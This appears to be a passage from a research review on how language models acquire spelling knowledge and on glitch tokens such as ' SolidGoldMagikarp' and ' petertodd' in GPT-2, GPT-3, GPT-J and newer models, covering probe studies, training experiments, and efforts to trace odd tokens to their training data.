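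Hiraoka and Inui mention in a footnote that linear probes could not extract characters from the embeddings of their models, whereas Watkins and Bloom's linear probes worked very well on GPT-J. The two studies used different models and different tokens. Hiraoka and Inui used only lowercase tokens of five or more letters with a leading space, and tested on tokens kept out of training. GPT-J's vocabulary has " table", "table" and "Table" as separate entries, and a probe trained on one of them will easily handle the others. This may explain some of the difference, but it is a guess, because neither study ran the other's test.

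Every token has its own embedding vector, so even a random vector identifies its token, and later layers could in principle use it to look up the spelling. A probe tested on tokens left out of its training can't detect this kind of look-up, because it detects only information that embeddings encode in the same way across many tokens. Amber seems to depend heavily on look-up, since its embeddings reveal little about letters and yet it spells more than half of its tokens correctly. Most likely, embeddings hold partial information about a token's letters, strongest for the first one, and later layers supply the rest.

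Hiraoka and Inui also searched for individual neurons that contribute to spelling. They scored each neuron by how much its activation raised the probability of the correct next letter, and kept those that ranked in the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens. These neurons clustered in the middle layers and near the output, and the middle cluster roughly matched the breakthrough. Because each neuron matters for so many tokens, they are probably part of the general procedure for spelling out a word rather than where the spellings of particular tokens are stored.

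### Grammar and meaning as clues

Grammar is one source of a model's spelling knowledge. About 12% of American English words contain a Y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned from context that a token is an adverb can predict that it contains a Y. Kaushal and Mahowald's probe for Y gave its highest scores to "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically".

To measure how far this goes, they trained the same probes on grammatical labels instead of embeddings. The labels gave a token's part of speech and whether it names a person, place or other entity. With labels from a standard grammar tool, the probes averaged an F1 of 52.3, barely above the control's 49.7. With a tagger they built on GPT-J's own embeddings, the probes reached 61.2. As expected, S and Y were among the easiest letters and Q among the hardest. The 61.2 may overstate the role of grammar, because the tagger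 outputs probabilities computed from the embedding, and these could also carry other information.

Meaning can help in a similar way, since several English words beginning with "fl" describe movement, such as "flap", "flutter" and "flicker". *The “spelling miracle”* uses the token "Phoenix" to illustrate the limits of such clues. GPT-3 associates it with a bird, a fire and a city in Arizona, and it is hard to see how these associations would lead to the letters P-H-O-E-N-I-X.

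### One word in many tokenizations

Kaushal and Mahowald also proposed that models learn spelling because the same word can be split into tokens in different ways. With a leading space, "dictionary" is one token for GPT-J, but without the space it becomes "d" and "ictionary". They estimated that a long word like this should appear in over 200 different tokenizations in one sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text. A model predicts text better if it treats all of these as the same word. It could learn each tokenization separately, but learning how tokens are spelled would cover all of them, including ones absent from its training data.

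They tested the idea on a small scale with CBOW, an older method that learns a vector for each token by predicting it from its neighbours. They trained six sets of vectors on 1.1 billion characters of the Pile. For four of the sets, they split each word in a nonstandard way with a fixed probability $\rho$, so that "schematics" might become "schema" and "tics" instead of the standard "sche", "mat" and "ics".

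| Tokenization | Average F1 of letter probes |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 60.55 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 63.23 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer, $\rho = 0.05$ | 66.00 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer, $\rho = 0.1$ | 65.64 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer, $\rho = 0.2$ | 64.23 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer, $\rho = 0.5$ | 62.33 |

Watkins gives the peak as 0.1, but the score at 0.05 is slightly higher. A little variation raised the score, but too much lowered it. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that with so little text, heavy variation leaves too few examples of each token. The effect is less than three points, though they report that it held across random seeds and splits. CBOW vectors are also very different from a large language model, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it contributes to GPT-3's spelling knowledge.

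Watkins had a different objection, which was that the proposal explains why spelling would be useful to a model but not how training would teach the model to spell.

### Training on scrambled text

Sato and Sasano went further towards filling that gap by training whole language models on text from which they had removed possible clues. They trained their main model, a 12-layer nanoGPT, on about 13 billion tokens of web text, once with ordinary BPE tokens and once with whole words as tokens. They also made two altered versions of the text. In one, they replaced each word piece with a fixed random string, which preserved grammar and sentence structure but removed the connection between a word's form and its meaning. In the other, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, so that "she" would become a different string in each place.

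| Training text | Letter-probe accuracy, BPE tokens | Letter-probe accuracy, whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Word pieces consistently replaced | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Sato and Sasano found that breaking the link between a word's form and its meaning removed all knowledge of letters when the tokens were whole words. To their surprise, some of that knowledge remained with BPE tokens, even when the text was complete gibberish.

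The explanation lies in the tokenizer. If the merge of B and C comes very early in BPE's list, the model will seldom see a token ending in B followed by one starting with C, because the tokenizer will usually have joined those two letters already. The letters in tokens therefore affect which tokens can appear next to each other, even in meaningless text. A model picks up these patterns as it learns to predict the next token, and its embeddings come to reflect the letters behind them.

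To check this, they built a tokenizer whose vocabulary was every string of one to three letters, with and without a leading space, and trained nanoGPT on the gibberish again. The probes scored 62.4%. When they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed the effect of the merges on neighbouring tokens, the score fell to 50.1%. The experiment cleanly identifies a mechanism that requires no understanding of language.

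English spelling rules are another source. Sato and Sasano cut ordinary text into chunks of three letters, so that " enterprise" became " ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probes were at chance (50.1%) for chunks that begin a word but reached 80.3% for later chunks. Sato and Sasano attribute this to the preceding letters, which restrict what can follow and so give information about a later chunk's spelling. With BPE, the probes scored 75.3% on short tokens at the start of a word, and they attribute the extra 25 points to the merge rules. This seems to overstate the effect of the merge rules, because BPE's short word-initial tokens include many whole words, such as " the", which have their own grammatical role and meaning, while " ent" is an arbitrary beginning.

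They also estimated the contributions of meaning and grammar. When they tested the probes only on letter pairs that had not occurred in the probes' training words, accuracy fell from 61.2% to between 57% and 58%. Accuracy was 58.2% when they stripped inflections such as "-ed" from the text before training the model, and 57.3% when they also stripped endings like "-ly" and "-tion". The paper describes the last two runs both as word-level and as using a BPE tokenizer, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

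NanoGPT also scored well below GPT-J on the same length-matched test, at 66.7% versus 84.0%. Larger models evidently learn much more about spelling, and they may draw on sources that contribute little in a model this small.

### Text that spells words out

The most obvious source of spelling knowledge is text in which people spell out words. Watkins suggests that a model could learn a few spellings from lines like "albatross a l b a t r o s s", then use alphabetical lists and rhymes to infer the spellings of other words.

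Kaushal and Mahowald found little evidence that models learn spelling mainly from alphabetical lists or spelled-out text. If alphabetical lists were the main source, first letters should be noticeably easier to probe than other letters, but they were only slightly easier, if at all. If spelled-out text were the main source, frequent tokens should be easier to probe because people spell common words more often, but these tokens tended to be slightly harder.

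Neither argument is strong. Hiraoka and Inui did find that first letters were much easier for their probes to read than later ones. Itzhak and Levy, working with RoBERTa-Large, found that their probe spelled frequent tokens better than rare ones. But frequent tokens also tend to be short, and short tokens are easier to spell, so Itzhak and Levy could not separate the effects of frequency and length. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they did not control for word lists and spelling rules in their training text. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to remove spelled-out words from the training text and train again.

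There is also reason to think that a model needs at least some text of this kind. Grammar and tokenization can place tokens that share a letter close together in the embedding space, which is enough for a probe because the researcher supplies the labels. But to write C-H-E-E-S-E, the model must also connect those groups of tokens with the separate tokens for C, H, E and S. It can learn that connection only from text in which single-letter tokens appear where they show how a word is spelled, as in spelled-out words or accidents of tokenization like "d" followed by "ictionary".

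### Supplying the letters directly

If models spend effort on inferring spelling, giving it to them should make training cheaper. Rabe and colleagues tested this with what they call spelling bee embeddings. Besides the usual embedding for each token, the model learns 256 vectors, one for each possible byte. The input vector for a token $t$ is the average of its own embedding and a sum over its first 16 bytes:

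$$e_{\text{chars}}(t) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\, e_{b_i}, \qquad e_{\text{bee}}(t) = \frac{e_{\text{tok}}(t) + e_{\text{chars}}(t)}{2}$$

Here $e_{b_i}$ is the vector for the token's $i$-th byte, and $\alpha$ is a constant that keeps the sum about as long as an ordinary token embedding. $R_i$ rotates the byte's vector by an amount that depends on its position in the token. Without the rotation, "listen" and "silent" would get the same sum.

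They trained pairs of models, with and without the change, on the same data in the same order. In the largest pair, the change improved letter counting but not word reversal, and it lowered the test loss (the average error in predicting the next token) from 2.912 to 2.897. Loss declines slowly as models grow, so even this small improvement is equivalent to about 8% of the training computation. The advantage held from the smallest models to the largest, and also when they trained a smaller model on ten times as much data. Most standard benchmarks improved slightly and a few got worse, but models of this size score close to zero or to chance on many of them.

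Leaving out the rotation made almost no difference to the loss (2.899), so for predicting ordinary text, which letters a token contains matters more than their order. Most surprisingly, a variant that dropped the token's own embedding and used only the bytes had a loss of 2.915, nearly as low as the standard model's.

Itzhak and Levy had tried something similar and found no benefit. They trained RoBERTa-Large's embeddings to encode spelling before the main training began, and a new probe could then spell 93.5% of held-out tokens. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training, the model's loss was within 0.01 of a randomly initialized model's. This is close to Rabe and colleagues' result, since their gain was only 0.015, though on a different prediction task. Itzhak and Levy also supplied the spelling only once, and training could overwrite it, while the byte vectors in the newer method supply it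 at every step. Both experiments suggest that having to infer spelling worsens a model's predictions only slightly.

### What a seldom-seen token would lack

Apart from the byte vectors, every source of spelling knowledge described here depends on the token occurring in training text. For example, a model can guess that a token contains a Y if it has seen the token used as an adverb. It can also learn from the tokens that come before and after it, or from text that gives its spelling. If a token never occurs in training, nothing ties its embedding to its letters, even if training changes the embedding in other ways, so the model should do no better with it than the probes did with random vectors. Later layers can't make up for this because they never had a chance to learn which spelling belongs to that embedding.

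The prediction is less clear for tokens that occur only a few times. Itzhak and Levy found less spelling information in rarer tokens, and Kaushal and Mahowald found slightly more, but both compared broad frequency bands of a vocabulary in which most tokens occur often. A few hundred tokens with almost no training would hardly change either average. Still, a model should learn some parts of a token's spelling before others. A few contexts may be enough for it to learn that a token is a plural noun, and so probably ends in S, long before it learns the other letters.

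Spelling bee embeddings would change the prediction for reading, because half of an unseen token's input vector would come from byte vectors trained through other tokens. The model would therefore receive the token's letters even the first time the token appears. But the method does not change the output embedding, so the model might be able to spell the token letter by letter and still fail to write it as a single unit.

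## What GPT-3 did when prompted with glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins accidentally discovered tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary that the model could barely handle. In January 2023 they were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, developing a method that searches for the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen output. The search works on embeddings, so they wanted to know which tokens were close together in the embedding spaces of GPT-2 and GPT-J. They grouped the tokens with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.

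Most of the clusters contained tokens with related meanings. To see what a cluster had in common, the researchers looked up the token nearest its centre, and in run after run they got the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These were unrelated to the cluster's theme and usually belonged to a different cluster. In GPT2-small and GPT-J, they lie unusually close to the average of all embeddings, which would put them near many centres at once. A web search explained little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about the strings, and it gave answers like "distribute".

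### Screening the vocabulary

GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3 share a vocabulary, so strings that looked odd in the open models could be tried on the closed one. Rumbelow and Watkins then screened the whole list:

1. They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a "Please repeat" prompt and gave it to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0.
2. They compared the answers with the tokens automatically, ignoring case and quotation marks and accepting a token that the model had spelled out with hyphens. A few thousand tokens failed.
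3. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible. This left 374 tokens.
4. They divided the 374 into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" tokens.

A token stayed on the list only if it failed with both models, so 374 isn't a count for either of them. The scoring in the second step was also lenient, whereas Tang and colleagues require an exact match even for repetition. Their much higher counts for newer models also include spelling and length tests.

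The last step required judgement, and Rumbelow and Watkins call their definition of "truly weird" fuzzy. They put a token in the "merely confused" group if at least one model could readily produce it, but not easily on its own. Besides headless tokens like "ignty", this group contains beginnings of words, such as " looph" and " irresist", punctuation, and single Japanese characters. It also contains " Leilan", which Watkins later studied as one of the strangest glitch tokens.

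### Evasions, substitutions and insults

Most of the well-known examples come from davinci-instruct-beta. Rumbelow and Watkins used twelve versions of the same request, with small changes in wording and quotation marks.

| Type of answer | Token in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | various | "I can't hear you." |
| Substitution | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Partial substitution | " TPPStreamerBot" | "The string is 'TPP practition'." |
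| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Spelling out | " strutConnector" | C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L |
| Unrelated remark | "MpServer" | "We are not amused." |

ChatGPT's responses were less colourful. It replaced a few tokens consistently, giving "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "reception" for " guiActiveUn", but with most glitch tokens it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

Some answers show that the model had learned something about the token. For " TPPStreamerBot", it answered "TPP practition", and it couldn't have produced the "TPP" without any information about the token. Similarly, one of its answers for " Skydragon" was "Dragons". When asked to repeat "龍喚士", which Google Translate renders as "dragon caller", it could produce " Dragonbound", another glitch token. It answered "Deity" to all twelve wordings of the request to repeat " Dragonbound".

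Other answers depended more on the model than on the token. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", an ordinary token that GPT-3 can repeat without trouble. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, though less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of the tendency to produce " newcom". Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that these few tokens occupy a privileged position in GPT-3's embedding space, but they couldn't check without access to the embeddings.

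A simpler explanation for the evasions may be that the model can't interpret the token. The prompt would then be much like a request to repeat an empty pair of quotation marks, and "I didn't hear you" is a reasonable reply to that. This is a guess, and it doesn't account for "dog". Running the twelve prompts with nothing between the quotation marks and comparing the answers would be a good test.

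Commenters on the second of the 2023 posts ran a control of this kind for a different prompt. One of them gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state, and asked for a sentence in which the inventor described itself. The model wrote "I am a powerful being", followed by a boast made partly of glitch tokens. The same prompt without any tokens produced "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The grand tone evidently came from the prompt, and the commenter called the result a "significant update on the pareidolia hypothesis". Pareidolia is the tendency to see meaningful patterns in noise.

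Nobody has published how often each type of answer occurred, apart from the estimate for " newcom". The examples that circulated were the most striking of thousands, so they show what the model could produce but not what it usually produced.

### Different answers at temperature 0

GPT-3 often gave different outputs for the same prompt when the prompt contained a glitch token, even at temperature 0, where the output should always be the same. When Rumbelow and Watkins prompted davinci-instruct-beta to repeat " guiActiveUn", it returned "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana".

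Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the cause was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and small differences in how the hardware carries out a calculation can change the last digits of a token's score. This usually makes no difference, because the best candidate scores well above the second. But if the two scores are almost equal, the error can reverse their order, and all the text that follows depends on which token is chosen. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that glitch tokens make these near-ties more common. They also reported that people with inside knowledge of GPT models had confirmed that the rounding problem was real but rare.

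The two answers for " guiActiveUn" fit a near-tie between "not" and "a" well, since both begin with "You are" and differ at the third word. But a near-tie can arise in any prompt with several reasonable continuations, so varying answers don't identify a glitch token by themselves. The variation also made the survey incomplete, because Rumbelow and Watkins rarely repeated a prompt more than 15 times. They expected that there was a lot more to find.

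### A repetition test with ordinary strings for comparison

The best-controlled experiment of early 2023 used two open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Neither was trained to follow instructions, and the "Please repeat" prompts almost never worked with them, so Rumbelow and Watkins switched to a three-shot prompt, which gives the model three worked examples and a fourth to complete. The examples repeated 'Turntable', ' expectation' and '215', which covered capitals, a leading space and digits. They tested 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

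| Model | Anomalous tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings are the most useful comparison because the models probably never saw them in training, yet all three repeated them about as well as English words. The tokenizer cuts a nonsense string into short, familiar tokens, and the model only has to copy them in order. The difficulty therefore arises when the whole string is a single token that the model hardly saw in training, not whenever a string is unfamiliar. GPT-J's perfect scores on both baselines also show that it understood the task.

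It's less clear why GPT2-xl did so much better than the much larger GPT-J. A commenter pointed to GPT-J's untied embeddings, which might make it harder to reproduce a rarely seen token. This can't fully explain the difference, because GPT2-small did as badly as GPT-J even though both GPT-2 models tie their embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the anomalous tokens lie close to the average embedding in GPT2-small and GPT-J but far from it in GPT2-xl. They proposed that tokens close to the average are harder to repeat, though three models are too few to establish this.

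The choice of tokens may also have affected the comparison. The researchers first noticed many of them because of their unusual position in GPT2-small and GPT-J, so the list may favour tokens that are anomalous in those two models. This might explain the gap between GPT2-xl and the other models, but the gap between anomalous tokens and nonsense strings is far too large to be explained this way.

### Reading a token and writing it

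To repeat a token, a model has to recognise it in the prompt and then select it from the whole vocabulary as the next token. If GPT-3 answers "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", either step could have failed.

A commenter asked text-davinci-003, at temperature 0, to list words associated with each known glitch token. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it gave "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide, Spread" and similar words, all near-synonyms of "distribute", the word that ChatGPT gave when asked to repeat the token. Text-davinci-003 didn't have to write the token, but it still responded as if the prompt had contained "distribute" or something like it. So the error most likely occurs when the model reads the token, rather than when it writes it.

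For " gmaxwell", the same prompt produced "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin" and other fitting words, since the token comes from the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell. The model associated the token with the right subject, so a failure to repeat it probably occurs when the model writes the token. For " attRot", the prompt produced words about deities and mythology, though the token is the name of a variable in the game Kerbal Space Program. Glitch tokens evidently fail in different ways, which a repetition test alone can't distinguish.

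Rumbelow and Watkins at first called the tokens "unspeakable" because GPT-3 seemed unable to output them. Watkins withdrew this in *The “spelling miracle”*, which reports that GPT-3 can output every one of them with enough changes to the prompt. He wrote that the model "tries really hard to avoid doing so", but labelled the phrase anthropomorphism. A model picks the token with the highest score, so if a token's score is always low, the model will almost always write something else, even when it is prompted for that token. This is enough to explain the evasions, without going as far as a theology blog Watkins cites, which compared them to the defence mechanisms of traumatised patients.

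GPT-3 can write "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a series of shorter tokens, and the text looks the same as if it had used the single token. To tell which it used, a researcher needs the token IDs of the output.

### Spelling trees for 124 glitch tokens

When asked to repeat a glitch token, GPT-3 sometimes spelled out a word instead. Watkins studied this with SpellGPT, his tool for drawing a tree of a token's likely spellings. The tool follows up to five possible next letters at each point, drops a branch once its cumulative probability falls below 0.01, and stops at 12 characters.

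Watkins applied it to 124 glitch tokens. Of these, 67 consisted only of Roman letters, with or without a leading space, and the most probable first letter was correct for 20% of the 67 (13 or 14 tokens). Picking a letter at random would succeed about 4% of the time, so the model seems to have had some information about a few of them. But "I" was the most probable first letter for a quarter of all 124 tokens, which suggests that the model defaults to "I" when it lacks information about the spelling. Any token that does begin with "I" would then count as correct by chance. Davinci-instruct-beta spelled 84% of ordinary tokens correctly in full, although with a different prompt.

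Much of the rest looks like default output. The sequences T-H-E, I-N-T-E-R and I-L-L-O-V-E were the most common, with 29 occurrences each. For the 57 tokens with other characters, 32% of the trees contained a run through the alphabet from A, and 18% contained an endless L-O-L-O-L-O. Some of these tokens, such as a row of hyphens, have no spelling in capital letters, so the model could hardly have answered correctly.

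Several trees had branches related to the token's meaning. The tree for " gmaxwell" had a very strong branch G-R-E-G. The token has no R and only one G, so the model must have connected the username with Maxwell's first name, probably from text in which both appeared. The token " Dragonbound" comes from a Japanese monster-slaying game, and its tree had branches for the words "dinosaur", "demon" and "devil". The tree for a Japanese fragment of a racehorse's name, which fans write in a mixture of Japanese and English, had a branch E-N-G-L-I-S-H.

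This would be expected if GPT-3 had seen these tokens a few times, enough to learn roughly what they refer to but not how to spell them. " gmaxwell" was therefore probably under-trained but not untrained. The trees show no such connection for most of the 124 tokens. GPT-3 may never have seen those tokens, or it may have learned something about them that the spelling prompt didn't bring out.

### The " petertodd" outputs

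The token " petertodd" became better known than any other except " SolidGoldMagikarp". When Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat it immediately, the model wrote "nothing is fair in this world of madness", spelled out in hyphenated capitals. Other prompts produced N-U-T-M-A-N and a few cruder phrases beginning with N-U-T. Using SpellGPT, Watkins extended the first message into a longer one about death and the realm of a god, and got other messages that were threatening or obscene.

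These messages may reflect something the model had learned about the token. Watkins felt that each glitch token had its own tone, which persisted over many outputs, and that " petertodd" had a dark one. Other prompts gave some support to the idea of stable associations. Text-davinci-003 often replaced " petertodd" with " Leilan", and when asked for stories about " petertodd" and the related token "ertodd", it wrote about gods or siblings who were both called Leilan.

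Watkins calls the other interpretation context feedback. GPT-3 predicts each letter from the text so far. N was by far its most probable first letter for " petertodd", and with some prompts N-O was among the most likely ways to go on. Once the text reads N-O-T, it looks more like the start of a message written in place of the spelling than an attempt to spell a name, and the model continues the message. Each further letter makes the message more likely. Watkins compares this to a pupil asked to spell a word on the blackboard who writes a rude remark in the same format.

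Watkins showed that an ordinary token can also lead GPT-3 to produce an ominous message in hyphenated capitals. GPT-3 tries to spell " Nixon" in the normal way, and one of its attempts is N-I-C-K-S-O-N. When Watkins added the letters I-R-E-P-R-E-S-E-N-T to the prompt, the model stopped spelling and produced a barely grammatical message that referred to the Seventies, the Cold War, power and the end of the world. These themes suit Nixon, so the content did depend on the token.

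The example therefore supports both interpretations and shows why " petertodd" is hard to judge. Anyone can check that Nixon is associated with the Cold War. For " petertodd", the obvious theme to look for is cryptocurrency, since the name belongs to a Bitcoin developer and a commenter reported that GPT-2 treats the token as a person from that field. But none of the messages that Watkins printed mention cryptocurrency. Without an independent record of what GPT-3 had learned about the token, a reader can find a theme in the messages but can't confirm that GPT-3 already associated it with the token.

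The longer messages also depended on Watkins's own choices. SpellGPT offers several continuations at each step and the user selects one, and for some messages he supplied the first letters too. He describes the results as "co-authored", warns of confirmation bias and pareidolia, and compares the process to fridge magnet poetry. To measure how far a user had pushed the model away from its own preferences, he calculated the geometric mean of the letter probabilities:

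$$\left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

A low value means that the user chose improbable letters. But a commenter pointed out that the measure rises with length if the text becomes predictable once it has begun. Suppose the first four letters have a probability of 0.1 each and the next 36 have 0.95 each. The score is 0.1 after four letters and 0.76 after forty, although the whole message has a probability of less than 1 in 60,000. Watkins agreed and added that the score approaches 1 when the model gets stuck in a loop.

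The model wrote the original sentence about a world of madness at temperature 0 without help, so user selection can't explain what it wrote. Next-letter prediction can, once the first few letters had departed from the correct spelling. The sentence also stood out among thousands of completions because it was memorable. On balance, the feedback of earlier letters into the context explains the form, length and fluency of these messages, while the evidence that " petertodd" had a dark meaning for GPT-3 is weak. Even the first letter varies between models, since the smaller curie-instruct-beta usually began the spelling correctly, with P. A fairer test would be to generate messages automatically for many glitch tokens and ordinary tokens, then have people sort the messages by tone without knowing which kind of token produced them. Watkins himself said the next step was to remove human choices.

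### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

ChatGPT changed while Rumbelow and Watkins were studying it. When they first asked it to repeat " Smartstocks", it answered "Followers". Two weeks later it answered "406", and after that it stalled. On 14 February 2023 they added a note to their first post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, but that davinci-instruct-beta still behaved very strangely in OpenAI's developer interface. Outsiders could see that ChatGPT's answers had changed, but could not tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model, filtered the input or done something else.

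The next change was a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, as a commenter on *The “spelling miracle”* explained. Rumbelow and Watkins had expected GPT-4 to keep the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A string without its own entry in the new vocabulary reaches the model as several shorter tokens, like the nonsense strings in the three-shot test, so the old problem disappears. The commenter believed that " davidjl", part of another username, was the only old glitch token to survive the change. The new vocabulary also introduced new glitch tokens, such as " ForCanBeConverted".

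Another commenter in the same discussion couldn't reproduce glitch behaviour in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The two accounts are compatible if the second commenter was trying the strings from early 2023. Those strings are a poor test of newer models, because the tokenizer may no longer treat each one as a single token.

### Reports on GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6

Of the three reports on newer models that Tang and colleagues cite, only the one on GPT-5 clearly concerns a vocabulary entry.

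*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The answer was in the wrong language but close in meaning, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the token, much as GPT-3 had with " gmaxwell".

Finke found the word by looking for likely glitch tokens among the unusual embeddings in gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI had made public. This helps with GPT-5 only if it shares a vocabulary with gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the document accompanying the models, describes their tokenizer as an extension of o200k, which OpenAI also used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke says GPT-5 uses o200k too, and its failure on a word chosen this way is some evidence that he is right.

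Finke then tested 50 Chinese tokens with unusual embeddings, many of them spam phrases. He asked several OpenAI models four times each to translate each token and name its language. The models succeeded on some tokens and failed on many others. Claude 4, a model from another company, always answered correctly, so the phrases aren't hard to understand. Finke concludes that the tokens the OpenAI models succeeded on were in their training data, and that the others probably weren't. The first conclusion is better supported, because a model might be trained on a few examples of a token and still fail to translate it.

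*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different effect in Claude Opus 5, triggered by a short message that refers to text "below" and then ends in a dash. Claude often replied with what looked like another user's message. Hruss first thought the model was leaking other people's prompts, but came to believe it was completing a prompt that seemed unfinished. One commenter who tried to replicate the effect saw it in about 70% of attempts, while another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the developer interface. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026), a blogger's account of 649 trials, covers a related trigger made of spaced hyphens. It cites a user who noticed that some replies began with a colon in the middle of a clause, as though the user's turn hadn't ended.

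Hyphens and dashes are among the most common characters in training text, so lack of training can't be the cause. The model seems to lose track of whose turn it is. This might still count as a glitch if the term is defined only by behaviour, but it involves a whole message rather than a single token and has no obvious connection with " SolidGoldMagikarp".

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". This is very weak evidence of glitch tokens, because language models can loop for many reasons and a loop doesn't show that any particular token caused it.

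Open models provide much better evidence that the problem has continued. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five open models and tested them in realistic tasks. When the models had to copy text containing such a token word for word, they failed 60.5% of the time. This rate is more notable because the sample included tokens that had failed only a spelling or length test.

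### What prompts to a closed model leave open

Other faults can produce strange output that looks to users just like the effect of a glitch token. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to write sequences of words that made no sense. Users could not trace the cause, but OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed the nonsense to a bug introduced by an update. The low-level programs that run the model produced wrong results on certain configurations of graphics processors, so the model chose slightly wrong token numbers.

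Single reports are even harder to interpret. AndroidInsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android. Я проверил* ("They found a word that breaks ChatGPT on Android. I checked") tested a user's claim that one Russian medical term had made ChatGPT print three screens of gibberish instead of a Serbian translation, but the journalist got a normal translation. The article suggests that the user may have had a different version of the model, that OpenAI may have fixed the fault, or that the answers vary. The term is also rare enough that the tokenizer probably splits it into several tokens rather than representing it as one.

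A careful series of prompts can show that a model reliably fails on one string but handles similar strings and the same string with a small change. If the tokenizer is public, a researcher can also check that the string is a single token. These results are strong evidence of a glitch token in the behavioural sense. They don't show how often the token occurred in training, because a low count, a later patch or an input filter could each produce the same wrong answer. A correct answer is just as ambiguous, since a company may have fixed one famous string and left the others alone.

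With an open model, a researcher can enter the token's number directly, without a hidden system prompt or filter, and read the score the model gives every possible next token. This shows whether the model narrowly preferred another token to the right one or gave the right one almost no probability, which can't be determined from an answer like "distribute" alone.

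## Tracing glitch tokens to their sources in the data

To fully explain a glitch token, researchers need to know how often its string occurred in the text used to build the tokenizer and how often the token occurred in the text used to train the model. OpenAI hasn't published either text for GPT-2 or GPT-3, so outsiders have had to work from the vocabulary, web pages where the strings still appear, and a recreation of GPT-2's training data.

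*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2 on WebText, a dataset of millions of web pages. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI started from the links in Reddit submissions that scored at least 3, up to December 2017. It then removed duplicates, Wikipedia and non-English pages, partly by rules it has not disclosed. Because OpenAI released neither the text nor the code, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open recreation called OpenWebText.

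If OpenAI built the tokenizer before removing duplicate pages from the training data, a variable name in the code of 50,000 near-identical shop pages could have become a token and then almost disappeared from that data.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it worked in this order. The GPT-2 paper doesn't mention a separate text for the tokenizer, and a commenter on the first of Rumbelow and Watkins's 2023 posts inferred that there wasn't one. Developers normally build a tokenizer from the text their model will read, since the tokenizer's purpose is to compress that text. But GPT-2's vocabulary contains "龍喚士", a term from the Japanese website of the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. This is odd if OpenAI had already removed the non-English pages, though the filter may have missed some.

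The question matters less for GPT-3, which inherited GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on a much larger mix of text. The text used to build the tokenizer therefore certainly differed from the text used to train the model.

### Token numbers as a record of lost text

GPT-2's token numbers partly reflect the text used to train its tokenizer. BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so a lower number means that the pair was more frequent when BPE merged it. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), a LessWrong writer known as Lao Mein used these numbers to infer how glitch strings had occurred in the text. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. Once BPE had built the first string, joining it to "Fan" was the most frequent merge left, so "Fan" must have followed almost every " TheNitrome".

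"GoldMagikarp" is token number 42,202, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes 1,251 places later. The longer token may come later because the name occurred in two forms. After a space, it begins with the token " Solid", but in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", Reddit's way of writing a username, it begins with "Solid". The two forms divide the occurrences of "GoldMagikarp" between them, so the merge for either form has a lower count than the merge for "GoldMagikarp" and happens later. This explanation is more likely than Lao Mein's suggestion that BPE built the shorter token when it had read only some of the user's posts, then corrected this after reading more, because BPE counts pairs over the whole text at every step.

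### Usernames from a counting forum

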